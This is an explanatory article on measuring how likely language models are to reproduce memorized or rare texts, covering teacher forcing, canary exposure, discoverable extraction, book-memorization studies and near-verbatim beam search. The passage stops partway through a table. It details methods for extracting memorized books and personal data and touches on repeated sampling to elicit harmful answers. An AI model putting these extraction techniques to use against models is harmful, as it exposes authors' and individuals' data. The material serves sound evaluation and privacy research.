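# How to prove that a language model can produce a text it rarely produces

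## What it means to say that a model can produce a text

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of numerical weights until the network predicts well what comes next. Most of what the weights hold is general, such as grammar and widely repeated facts. For reasons researchers only partly understand, a model can also memorize individual passages closely enough to reproduce them word for word, such as a chapter of a novel or somebody's phone number.

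Whether a particular model can produce a particular passage now matters in court and in safety testing. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than a hundred pending lawsuits over copyright and generative AI, an increasing number of them about outputs. Developers face a similar question about hazardous text before they release a model. The target text is the passage, or defined set of passages, at issue. A model may be able to produce the target text and still almost never do so, so a person who prompts it a few times without seeing the text learns little about whether the model can produce it.

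### How a model gives a passage a probability

Language models process text as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the network computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. In Lemley and Cooper's example, "cat" may get a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" after "The dog barked at the". A separate procedure, the decoding rule, uses these probabilities to pick one token and appends it to the text. The network then computes new probabilities for the next position, using the same weights.

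Several decoding rules are in common use:

- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. The same prompt then gives the same output every time, apart from small differences that hardware and numerical precision can introduce.
- Full sampling draws from the whole vocabulary in proportion to the probabilities.
- Top-k sampling discards all but the k most probable tokens, rescales what remains and draws from that.
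- Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

A temperature setting can also flatten or sharpen the probabilities before the draw.

The generation probability of a target text is the probability that the model, given a stated prompt and decoding rule, outputs that text in one attempt. It is a product with one factor per token:

P(text | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(last token | prompt, all earlier tokens)

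The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a text gets longer. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage in which every token has a probability of 90%. The model produces the whole passage about 0.5% of the time if it is 50 tokens long, and about 0.0027% of the time if it is 100 tokens long. A model can therefore predict every token well and still have a very low probability of generating the whole passage. For example, if a 50-token passage has a generation probability of only 0.1%, its token probabilities average about 87% (geometric mean).

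Whether a model reproduces a text in a test can depend on the decoding rule alone. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) gave the open model Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens (the prefix) of a 100-token training passage and checked whether it produced the other 50 (the suffix). Greedy decoding failed to reproduce the full suffix. It matched the first 36 tokens, but the correct next token ranked second, so it chose a different one and the rest of the output diverged. Under top-k sampling with k = 40, the same model given the same prefix produces the exact suffix 16.2% of the time.

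### Why possibility alone proves nothing

A language model that samples from its full distribution can produce any text. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, note that a GPT-style model gives every token a probability above zero. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also above zero. This holds even for texts the model would produce only by an extremely unlikely coincidence, such as tomorrow's newspaper. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) therefore counts a near-exact copy as evidence of memorization only when its probability is high enough to rule out coincidence.

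Top-k sampling has the opposite effect. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran human-written books, news reports and encyclopedia articles through five open models and counted how often the writer's next token was not among the k tokens the model rated most likely, which are the only ones top-k sampling keeps. About 18% of tokens were excluded with k = 10, and about 8% with k = 50. A single excluded token gives the whole passage a probability of zero. If exclusions were independent, only about 1.5% of 50-token passages would survive a cutoff of k = 50. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that exclusions can depend on one another, so the true share may be quite different, but much ordinary prose clearly cannot be produced under such a rule, however many samples are drawn. Removing the cutoff makes all of it possible again without changing the weights.

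Saying that a model can produce a text also means little if any prompt is allowed, because the prompt can contain the text. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) told a chat model, OLMo 2 32B Instruct, to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. It repeated 70.1% of them exactly. It also repeated 70.6% of 3,000 passages from entries created after its training, so success at this task is not evidence of what the model has stored.

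Jiang and Haghtalab prove more generally that, for almost any setting of the weights in a GPT-style network, any chosen output can be produced by some numerical input. They demonstrate this by making GPT-2 produce a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published in 2025, years after the model was trained. The proof assumes direct control over the vectors that the network receives, which a person typing a prompt does not have, so it does not show that a typed prompt could do the same. Still, the existence of an input that produces a text is, by itself, poor evidence that the text was already in the model.

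A useful claim therefore needs a probability threshold, and the right one depends on what is at stake. Setting a threshold for memorization requires a comparison with similar text that the model cannot have seen. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues used 0.1% as a cautious scientific threshold for 50-token suffixes, but added that a different one might be reasonable in copyright law when it takes thousands of prompts to produce a single copy. Hayes and colleagues deliberately prescribe no threshold, because a rate that is harmless for a stock phrase may be intolerable for personal data.

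### Rare prompts and rare outputs

A text can be rare because hardly anyone types the prompt that leads to it. It can also be rare because even the right prompt leads to it only now and then. The rate at which it appears in use combines the two:

rate = sum over all prompts of (how often the prompt occurs) × (generation probability given that prompt)

*Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* is a nearly pure example of a text that is rare because its prompt is rare. When Cooper, Lemley and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B the book's opening words and used a deterministic decoding procedure, the model produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. Few people give a bare model those words and let it run, but for anyone who does, the result is close to certain. An output can also be rare even when the prompt stays the same. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers sent a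 model 50 harmful requests 100 times each, with the same wording and at an ordinary temperature. They checked the answers manually and found at least one harmful answer for roughly 42% of the requests.

Two models can produce a text at the same average rate even though it is much easier to get from one of them. Suppose that each produces a target text once per million requests on average. In the first, one request in a million contains a phrase that always triggers the text, while in the second, every request has a one-in-a-million chance of producing it. Anyone who learns the phrase can get the text from the first model whenever they want and can share the phrase with others. With the second model, they can only keep asking, and they need about three million attempts for a 95% chance of getting the text.

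The two cases also call for different methods, and recent research divides the same way, as the overview in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) shows. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) always take the most probable token, so all the randomness comes from the input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) holds the query fixed and estimates the probability of a harmful answer to it, down to about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. In real use, both the query and the sampled answer vary. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query its own "elicitation probability" and find that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

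### Four claims that need different evidence

People who say that a model "has" a text or "can produce" it may mean that the model has memorized the text, that some prompt will make the model output it, or that it will appear in ordinary use. People who deny all three mean that the text is absent from the model.

A model has memorized a training text if its weights store that text, whether or not the model ever outputs it. The evidence is a probability too high for the text's general predictability to explain. In Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* had higher probabilities than any passage in a matched later novel by the same author. Passages covering only 12.3% of the book would, with 95% probability, appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. The rest of the memorized text is in the weights, but no realistic amount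 of sampling would produce it verbatim.

Extraction means prompting a model to output a text it has memorized. One success can prove extraction if the text is long and distinctive enough to rule out a lucky guess and the prompt did not supply it.

A claim about what a model does in ordinary use needs a sample of ordinary prompts, and there is little evidence of this kind. Lemley and Cooper call the frequency of unintended reproduction poorly understood. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) defines non-adversarial reproduction as verbatim reproduction in answer to natural prompts that serve some realistic task. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared ordinary prompts with extraction prompts on three open models whose full training data they could search. Prompts that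 opened with 50 tokens of a training document produced 4 to 57 times as much near-verbatim recall as natural sentences did.

When given no prompt or a single common word, the models reproduced about as much training text as under the prefix prompts, or more, in three of four pairings of model and training corpus. Most of this text was duplicated licenses, code and templates, so the result is weak evidence about novels or private records. But it does show that a prefix test does not put an upper limit on how much training text a model reproduces unprompted. Barmina and colleagues also caution that a low overall tendency to reproduce training text does not show that a model cannot produce a given document.

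An absence claim is the claim that the model cannot produce the target text, or in practice will not. It is the hardest of the four claims to support. Lemley and Cooper describe an attempt to extract Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* from Llama, which was trained on it. Prompts of various lengths produced fluent prose, including characters' names that the prompts had not mentioned, but no near-copy of the book. The model may never have memorized the text, or it may have memorized it but these prompts and this decoding rule failed to extract it. In a commercial product, a filter may also block a passage that the underlying model has memorized. How strongly such failures support an absence claim depends on how many attempts were made and how likely each was to succeed.

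### What a testable claim must fix

Two evaluators can reach opposite answers about the same text without either making a mistake, if they leave any of these open:

- The model version. Further training changes the weights, and so may change the answer. For a commercial product, the version includes the filters and other software around the model.
- The decoding rule, with its settings. Pythia's 16.2% belongs to k = 40 at temperature 1, and under greedy decoding it becomes zero.
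- The permitted prompts. These might be only the words that precede the passage in the original, only everyday requests, or anything that does not contain the target text.
- The matching rule. Llama's *Harry Potter* had American spelling where the reference copy had British, so an exact comparison would reject pages that any reader would recognize. A near-verbatim rule allows a stated number of changed, added or missing tokens. Loose rules err in the other direction. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an automatic rule that accepted any answer without a listed refusal phrase reported success on all 50 requests, against the 42% or so from manual inspection.
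- The query budget, meaning the number of attempts that the evaluator or user is assumed to make.

A complete claim might be that Llama 3.1 70B, sampling with k = 40 at temperature 1 and given the 50 tokens before a certain passage in a book, has a 95% probability of reproducing the next 50 tokens exactly in at least one of 1,000 attempts. Anyone who has the weights and the book can check that. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues call a text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the test for memorization and is nearly certain to appear within a stated number of queries.

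### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model produces a text with probability p in each independent sample, the chance of getting it at least once in n samples is at least q when n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p). Hayes and colleagues based their measure of extraction on this relation.

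If the probability p of producing a text is 1 in 10,000 per attempt, an evaluator needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator who stops at 1,000 has a 90% chance of never seeing it. Yet a service that receives a million requests a day, each with this probability, will produce the text about 100 times a day, and a day without it is practically impossible. If only one in a thousand of those requests has this probability, the service will produce the text about once every ten days.

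One occurrence may be all that a user needs. Hayes and colleagues point out that someone seeking a credit card number can check candidates elsewhere, so a success on the fifth try is as good as one on the first. They suggest that a developer could estimate how many queries an attacker can make and ensure that extraction would take more, if necessary by limiting the rate of requests. A limit on attempts fully protects a passage that is unlikely enough. For a passage with p = 10⁻²¹, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues calculate that a 95% chance of producing it would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe.

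The formula assumes that p stays the same and that attempts are independent. Under greedy decoding p is either 0 or 1, so repeating the attempt adds nothing. When the prompts differ, each has its own probability, and the chance of at least one success becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. They note that evaluations usually use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes low-probability events at that volume as "eventual certainties". Plain sampling cannot find such events in advance, because at p = 1 in a billion an evaluator would need about three billion attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the text at least once.

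## Computing the probability of a known text without sampling it

Sampling is a slow way to measure a small probability. If a model produces a passage once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator needs roughly 100,000 outputs to estimate that rate to within about 10%. An evaluator who already has the passage can calculate the rate from a single run of the model, without generating any text. The evaluator feeds in the passage, looks up the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it, and multiplies these probabilities. Machine-learning researchers call this teacher forcing.

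### The calculation, step by step

For a model that writes from left to right, the steps are:

1. Split the passage into a prefix, which serves as the prompt, and a suffix, which is the part to score. Fifty tokens each is the usual choice.
2. Run the whole passage, suffix included, through the network once. At each position the network outputs a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next.
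3. Apply the decoding rule at each position in the suffix. For top-k sampling at temperature 1, this means keeping the k highest scores and converting them into probabilities that add up to 1.
4. Look up the probability of the token that actually comes next in the passage, and take its logarithm.
5. Add up the logarithms for the whole suffix. The exponential of the sum is the generation probability.

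Adding logarithms gives the same answer as multiplying probabilities but avoids the rounding errors that occur when a product becomes tiny. In the earlier example, where every token has a probability of 90%, each token contributes ln 0.9, or about −0.105. Fifty tokens add up to −5.27, and e^−5.27 is about 0.5%. A hundred tokens add up to −10.54, which gives about 0.003%.

One improbable token can greatly lower the probability of the whole text. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the text has a probability of about 0.5%. If one of those tokens has a probability of 1% instead, the text's probability falls to about 0.006%.

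In step 2, the network always receives the correct text up to each position, even where it would have generated something else. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) explains why in its scoring of a translation model. If the model predicts an early word wrong and that word is fed back in as input, the errors compound, and the later scores no longer measure the probability of the target text.

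The calculation agrees with sampling. Hayes and colleagues took 250 Wikipedia passages from the training data of Pythia 6.9B, generated 1,000 continuations of each, and found that the passages appeared about as often as the computed probabilities predicted. In their study of memorized books, Cooper and colleagues scored a whole suffix in one pass, which takes less time than generating a single continuation. With Pythia 1B they scored 10,000 passages in about two and a half minutes. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes an open toolkit from Meta that takes prompts and target texts and returns a score for each token.

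### Exposure: ranking a secret among its alternatives

A probability is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Carlini and colleagues dealt with this by planting secrets, which they called canaries, in the training data. In one experiment they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. They then scored the sentence with each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers in it.

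The score was the log-perplexity, which is −log₂ of the text's probability, so a lower score means a more probable text. The planted number had the lowest score, 14.63. The next lowest score, 18.56, went to a number that differed from it in one digit. Each one-point drop doubles the probability, so the model gave the planted number about 15 times the probability of the second number.

From the secret's position in this ranking, Carlini and colleagues defined its exposure:

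exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

With a billion candidates, a secret that ranks first has an exposure of about 30, and one that ranks in the middle has an exposure of 1. An exposure of 10 means the secret ranks in the top thousandth. The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates, so exposures from different kinds of secret are not directly comparable.

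Google used the method on Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on messages from millions of users. The team inserted phrases made partly of random words into the training data, each between 1 and 10,000 times. The rarest phrases had negligible exposure, and even a phrase inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, far too low for the model to suggest it. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), an audit of models that predict people's movements, credits exposure with influencing later audits of production systems.

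*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses exposure because it can reveal memorization that never reaches the output. The paper plants codes in training examples and compares the true code's probability with those of other codes. This comparison can show a slight increase in the true code's probability even when the model never writes it.

The measure works less well for ordinary prose, since nobody can list all the passages an author might have written instead. Carlini and colleagues could avoid scoring every nine-digit number by fitting a slightly lopsided bell curve to a sample of scores. Hayes and colleagues tried the same curve on continuations of five emails from the Enron archive, which was part of Pythia's training data. It fitted all five poorly, and the shape of the distribution differed between emails.

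### What a greedy test misses

For real training text, Carlini and other researchers later adopted a simpler test, which they called discoverable extraction. The evaluator prompts the model with a prefix from the training data, lets it continue by greedy decoding, and records a yes or no for each passage depending on whether the output matches the suffix exactly. Developers have used this test in their reports on new models, including Gemini, Gemma and Llama.

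Greedy decoding is reasonable for a single attempt at a strongly memorized passage, since random sampling produces more varied text and so should be less likely to reproduce existing text. But greedy decoding chooses the most probable token at each step, which need not lead to the most probable passage. In the random-number experiment, the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, while the planted number began with 2. Greedy decoding would have missed the planted number at the first digit, even though the model ranked that number first out of a billion.

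Hayes and colleagues give four more examples from Pythia 12B, besides the passage with a 16.2% probability under top-k sampling. In one, the prompt is the start of a Wikipedia entry on a Polish village. Greedy decoding reproduced the original continuation, except that it placed the village south-west of a nearby town instead of east of it. A test based on greedy decoding therefore records a failure, although top-k sampling produces the exact text 9.74% of the time. A rule that accepts near-verbatim matches would also have detected this case.

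Under their replacement, a passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent attempts with the same prefix have a probability of at least p of producing the exact suffix at least once. The greedy test is the special case in which n and p are both 1. An evaluator needs only the generation probability from the five steps above to calculate p for any n, or n for any p, using the formula for repeated attempts. For the passage that Pythia 12B reproduces 16.2% of the time, 17 attempts give a 95% chance of success.

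Hayes and colleagues scored 10,000 Enron emails. With Pythia 2.8B, greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the suffixes, while 9.04% had a nonzero probability under top-k sampling with k = 40. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The top-k figures are loose upper limits because they include suffixes that would take an enormous number of attempts to produce and some that a model might produce without having memorized them.

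A greedy test can also overstate what a user is likely to see. With Pythia 2.8B, sampling matches the greedy rate only after more than 17 attempts if success means a 50% chance of getting the text, and after more than 169 if it means a 99.9% chance. A service that limits users to a few attempts may therefore reveal less than its greedy rate suggests.

The two methods can rank models differently. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate on these emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data. But in Hayes and colleagues' comparison, GPT-Neo had the higher extraction rate for every number of attempts at the same required probability. A developer who used the greedy rate to choose the safer model would have chosen GPT-Neo, even though more of the emails can be extracted from it by sampling.

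### Two hundred books and fourteen models

The book study by Cooper and colleagues is the largest application of the method to specific works. They tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3, a torrented collection of nearly 200,000. They drew 100 of the books at random and picked the other 100 by hand, including bestsellers, obscure academic titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. Meta had trained its Llama models on Books3, and the research group EleutherAI had trained Pythia on it. Nobody outside the companies that made the DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma models in the study knew whether those models had been trained on it too.

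Nobody knew either how the developers had cut the books into pieces for training, so Cooper and colleagues moved a window along each text. They took 100 tokens from the start of the book, scored the last 50 given the first 50, moved forward by 10 characters and did it again. *The Great Gatsby*, at 270,870 characters, yields about 27,000 overlapping passages. They counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1% under top-k sampling with k = 40 and temperature 1. Then they calculated how much of the book such suffixes cover:

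coverage = (characters that lie in at least one suffix with probability ≥ threshold) ÷ (all characters in the book)

This is a generous way to count. Fifty tokens usually span 150 to 200 characters, so almost every character lies in 15 to 20 different suffixes, and it counts as covered if any one of them succeeds. The suffixes overlap deliberately, to find memorized stretches wherever they begin. But coverage therefore describes the most favorable starting points, and a user who begins at an arbitrary place may do worse.

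A low average extraction rate can hide near-complete memorization of individual books. Llama 3.1 70B has memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*, and suffixes that it reproduces at least a quarter of the time cover 54% of the book. Yet on random passages from Books3, the same model reached the 0.1% threshold on only about 0.6% of passages, which was still the highest rate of the models in this part of the study. A model that had memorized six books in every thousand from cover to cover, and nothing of the others, would also average 0.6%. Defendants in copyright cases often cite averages like this when they call memorization a rare bug.

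*Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* differ just as sharply. The table gives the percentage of each book covered by suffixes with probabilities at or above each of three thresholds.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89 | 75.44 | 43.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
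| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48 | 15.00 | 4.40 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B covers about 96.3% of *Harry Potter*. All three models had both books in their training data, so a book's presence there is a poor guide to how much of it a model can reproduce. In general, larger models memorized more, and each new generation of Llama memorized more than the one before. But size alone doesn't determine how much of a book a model covers. Llama 1 65B is nearly as large as Llama 3.1 70B but covers far less of *Harry Potter*, and at the 50% threshold, the much smaller Pythia 12B covers slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B does.

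Most of the books looked more like *Sandman Slim* than *Harry Potter*. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, coverage was below 2% for most books, though it exceeded 10% for many. Half of the sample was hand-picked, and Cooper and colleagues do not claim that the sample represents Books3 as a whole.

A high score also does not show where the model learned the passage. The seven largest models, from several companies, had all memorized the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Both contain famous quotations that appear on many websites, so a model could have learned them without training on the novel. A negative control using unseen text supports treating a score that meets the 0.1% threshold as evidence that the model memorized the words from somewhere.

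### The effect of a longer prefix

The results for *Beloved* also show how much the prefix matters. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B covers about 12.5% of the novel with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes, using 50-token suffixes in both cases. An evaluator who ran only the standard test would have concluded that the model had memorized about an eighth of the book.

Carlini and colleagues had seen the same effect on a very small scale. They added one sentence containing a social security number to the training text of a model with about 600,000 parameters. When they gave the model the introductory words and the first two to four digits, it completed the number.

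Cooper and colleagues tried prefixes of 25 to 800 tokens on several books and found that coverage began to level off as the prefixes grew. Llama 3.1 70B has memorized most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but some long stretches of the book stayed below the threshold at every prefix length. On a novel published after the model's training, longer prefixes raised only the copyright notice above the threshold, so the added context was not simply making any text predictable.

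A low score applies only to the prefix that produced it. A longer prefix makes the test more sensitive to memorized text but less like ordinary use, because few users type 800 tokens of a novel to get the next 50.

### From scored passages to a whole book

High scores on short passages do not mean that the model can write out the whole book. The scoring procedure starts every window with the author's own words, so anyone using it to obtain a book would already need at least half of it. Errors also accumulate in continuous sampling. Even if a model reproduced each 50-token stretch 90% of the time, its chance of reproducing a thousand in a row would be about 10⁻⁴⁶.

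To generate *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues replaced random sampling with beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations at once (eight in this case) and keeps those with the highest total probability. Beam search involves no randomness, so the same setup produces the same text again. The prompt was "Mr. and Mrs. D", from the opening line of the first chapter. The program added 50 tokens at a time and used at most the latest 3,000 tokens as context. Once the prompt had dropped out of that context, the model was working entirely from text it had generated.

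The program helped the model only at the end of a chapter, where the model tended to output an end-of-text signal. The program replaced that signal with the heading of the next chapter. The resulting text had a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 means identical to the original. Most differences were in spacing, capitals and how italics were marked, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph.

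Cooper and colleagues found this setup after trying only a handful of configurations, but they chose the book because its scores were high throughout, and they describe it as an extreme case. Their result proves that this model can reproduce this book, but we can't infer from it how many other books could be reproduced.

Beam search can also help with passages that have much lower scores. Top-k sampling takes about a thousand attempts on average to produce a suffix with a probability of 0.1%. In later work, Cooper and colleagues found that beam search can often produce a near-verbatim copy of such a suffix on the first attempt.

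### Scoring a hazardous text

The calculation also works for text that isn't in the training data. Hayes and colleagues suggest using it to measure the risk that a model will output any chosen text, including harmful content. An evaluator could put a request in the prefix and dangerous instructions in the suffix, and then, without having the model generate anything, compute how likely it is to write those instructions. A developer could repeat the measurement after each round of safety training, even when the probability is far too low to detect by sampling.

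To compute this probability, the evaluator must have a copy of the text and keep it secure. The method suits an organization that already has the document and wants to know whether a model could output it, but it doesn't help find hazardous text that nobody on the evaluation team has seen. The probability also covers only one wording. A model that is very unlikely to produce a particular set of instructions may still readily produce the same instructions in other words.

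The individual token probabilities can be more informative than their product. Consider two models that each have a probability of about 6 in 10 million of producing a certain 50-token text. The first gives every token 75%. The second gives the opening token one in a million and each of the others 99%. Once the opening token is supplied, the second model will complete the text about 61% of the time, while the first still has almost no chance. If the second model's opening token is improbable because the model has learned to refuse the request, the low total reflects that refusal, and the text itself may well be in the weights.

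### Limits of the calculation

Teacher forcing requires the model's probability for each token of a text that the evaluator supplies. Anyone can get these probabilities from a model with open weights, and a developer can get them from its own models. An outsider who sees only a commercial system's answers has to use sampling instead.

Even with full access, the method works better on base models, which continue a text, than on chat models, which reply to it. Cooper and colleagues tested only base models. A chat model may respond to half a paragraph of a novel with a question or a comment, so a score may be low because the model tends to reply instead of continuing the text. If a model writes hidden reasoning before it answers, the answer's probability also depends on that reasoning, which varies between attempts.

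Tokenization causes two smaller difficulties. Most strings can be divided into tokens in more than one way, and the calculation counts only one division, so strictly it gives a lower bound on the string's probability. Models also divide text differently, so 50 tokens may cover more of a book in one model than in another. Cooper and colleagues handled this by comparing models at the same character positions.

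Small choices in preparing the input can also change the results. Many models train on text with a special token at the start, but Pythia's software does not add it automatically, and Hayes and colleagues had left it out. When Cooper and colleagues repeated the test on the Enron emails with the token included, the share of suffixes that Pythia 1B had any chance of producing rose from 5.27% to 5.52%, while the greedy rate fell from 0.76% to 0.74%.

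A single pass is not enough for diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several steps, in an order that can vary from run to run. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) adapted the calculation to these models in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*. For any one order, they multiply the probabilities of the correct tokens, each given the text already in place. The product varies with the order, so they estimate the text's probability by averaging over repeated trials.

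The number of steps also matters, because the model chooses the tokens it fills in during a single step independently of one another. Luo and colleagues prove that, for a fixed order, splitting steps into smaller ones never lowers the probability of an exact copy, provided that extra correct context never makes the remaining tokens harder to recover. In one of their examples, the diffusion model LLaDA-8B correctly reproduced an email address from its training data when it filled in the blanks over several steps, but got it wrong when it filled them all in at once.

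## Counting near-copies as well as exact copies

Teacher forcing gives the probability of one exact string of tokens. If the model writes the same passage with one comma missing, an exact test counts that as a failure, although few readers would notice the difference. A recognizable copy may therefore be much more likely than an exact one.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B produces the exact continuation of one passage 14.3% of the time under top-k sampling with k = 40. A slightly different version has a probability of 14.8%, and another has 6.7%. Greedy decoding produces the 14.8% version, so a greedy test for exact copies fails. The near-copies that Cooper and colleagues found for this passage have a total probability of 71.6%, five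 times that of the exact copy.

The exact probability can be zero for a passage that the model reproduces on most attempts. The Books3 copy of *The Great Gatsby* contains a typing error, "whe Daisy tumbled short of his dreams", where Llama 2 70B writes "when". Under top-k sampling, the misspelled version has a probability of zero, the corrected version has a probability of 62.8%, and all the near-copies found together have a probability of 86.3%.

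### Distance and tolerance

To count near-copies, an evaluator needs a measure of how far one text is from another. The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two token sequences differ. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of substitutions, insertions and deletions needed to turn one sequence into the other.

Suppose a model adds one token at the start of a 50-token passage and gets everything else right. Every later token shifts by one place, so the Hamming distance can be as high as 50. The Levenshtein distance is only 2, counting the added token and the final token that no longer fits within the 50.

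The tolerance is the largest distance that still counts as a copy. The near-verbatim probability of a passage is then a sum over every text within the tolerance:

P(near-copy | prefix) = sum of P(text | prefix) over all texts within the tolerance

With a tolerance of zero, this is the ordinary generation probability. Cooper and colleagues mostly used a Levenshtein tolerance of 5 on 50-token suffixes.

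### Too many variants to score

Teacher forcing could score each near-copy in turn, but there are far too many of them. Llama 1 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each of the 50 positions allows 31,999 substitutions. Counting substitutions alone, the number of texts within the tolerance is:

| Changes allowed | Number of texts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| Up to 1 | 1 + 50 × 31,999 = 1,599,951 |
| Up to 2 | about 1.25 × 10¹² |
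| Up to 5 | about 7 × 10²⁸ |

Insertions and deletions add still more near-copies. Nearly all of them are nonsense, such as a famous sentence with "jazz" in place of "the", and have negligible or zero probability.

An evaluator could instead sample continuations and count how many fall within the tolerance. This gives an unbiased estimate but is as slow as sampling for exact copies. It takes about 100,000 samples when the near-verbatim probability is 0.1%.

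### Decoding-constrained beam search

Cooper and colleagues search for the few near-copies that matter. Their method adapts beam search, the procedure that produced *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B. Ordinary beam search ranks continuations by the model's full probabilities, which are not the probabilities that apply under top-k sampling. The adapted version applies the decoding rule at every step. With a beam of 20 and k = 40, it works like this:

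1. Run the prefix through the model. Discard all but the 40 most probable next tokens, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and keep the best 20 as the beam.
2. Extend each of the 20 partial texts with each of its own 40 permitted tokens. This gives 800 candidates. Multiply each partial text's probability by that of its new token.
3. Keep the 20 most probable candidates and discard the rest.
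4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the last token. At that point keep all 800 candidates, since their probabilities are already known.
5. Compare each candidate with the target text, and add up the probabilities of those within the tolerance.

The total is a guaranteed lower bound on the true near-verbatim probability, apart from small rounding errors. The 800 candidates are all different texts, and one attempt can produce only one of them, so adding their probabilities counts nothing twice. Each probability is exact under the stated decoding rule and involves no random sampling. Including any near-copy that the search missed could only raise the total.

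Zero would also be a valid lower bound, so the method is useful only if the beam keeps the right texts. It usually does for memorized passages. If a 50-token text has a probability of at least 0.1%, at most nine of its tokens can have a probability of 50% or less. Each of the other 41 or more has a probability above 50%, which makes it the model's first choice, so the text stays near the top of the ranking almost throughout.

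A beam of 20 cannot drop a text whose running probability stays above 1/21, or about 4.8%. Dropping it would require 20 other texts at least as probable, and the 21 probabilities would then add up to more than 1. Below that level the search can drop the text, and the evidence that it works well comes from experiments.

A refined version of the search also discards any partial text that can no longer finish within the tolerance, which leaves room for others that can. This only requires counting mismatches for the Hamming distance, but the Levenshtein distance is harder to track because a later insertion or deletion can realign a text. In tests on *Winnie-the-Pooh*, the refined search found at least as many extractable passages as the basic one in every setting, though Cooper and colleagues show that it could in principle find fewer.

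### What the search costs

For one passage with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, exact scoring processes 100 tokens. The beam search processes 1,030 tokens, the same as drawing 20 samples. Drawing 100,000 samples processes about 4.9 million tokens, nearly 4,800 times as many as the beam search.

The 100,000-sample figure applies to passages at the 0.1% threshold. A passage with a near-verbatim probability of 10% needs only about 900 samples for the same relative precision. But an evaluator who doesn't know the probabilities in advance can't tell which passages will need fewer samples.

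Cooper and colleagues checked the method against sampling on a passage from *The Great Gatsby* with Llama 2 7B. The search gave a lower bound of about 1%, which was 89% of the estimate from large-scale sampling. Twenty samples produced no near-copies.

### How much exact matching misses

The main experiments used base models and text from their training data. For Wikipedia and the Enron emails, Cooper and colleagues tested the first 100 tokens of each of 10,000 documents. For books, they moved a 100-token window along the text 20 characters at a time. The table gives the percentage of passages that count as extracted under each test. The last two columns use top-k sampling with k = 40 and a threshold of 0.1%. The final column also allows a Levenshtein distance of up to 5.

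| Model | Text | Greedy, exact | Sampling, exact | Sampling, near-verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
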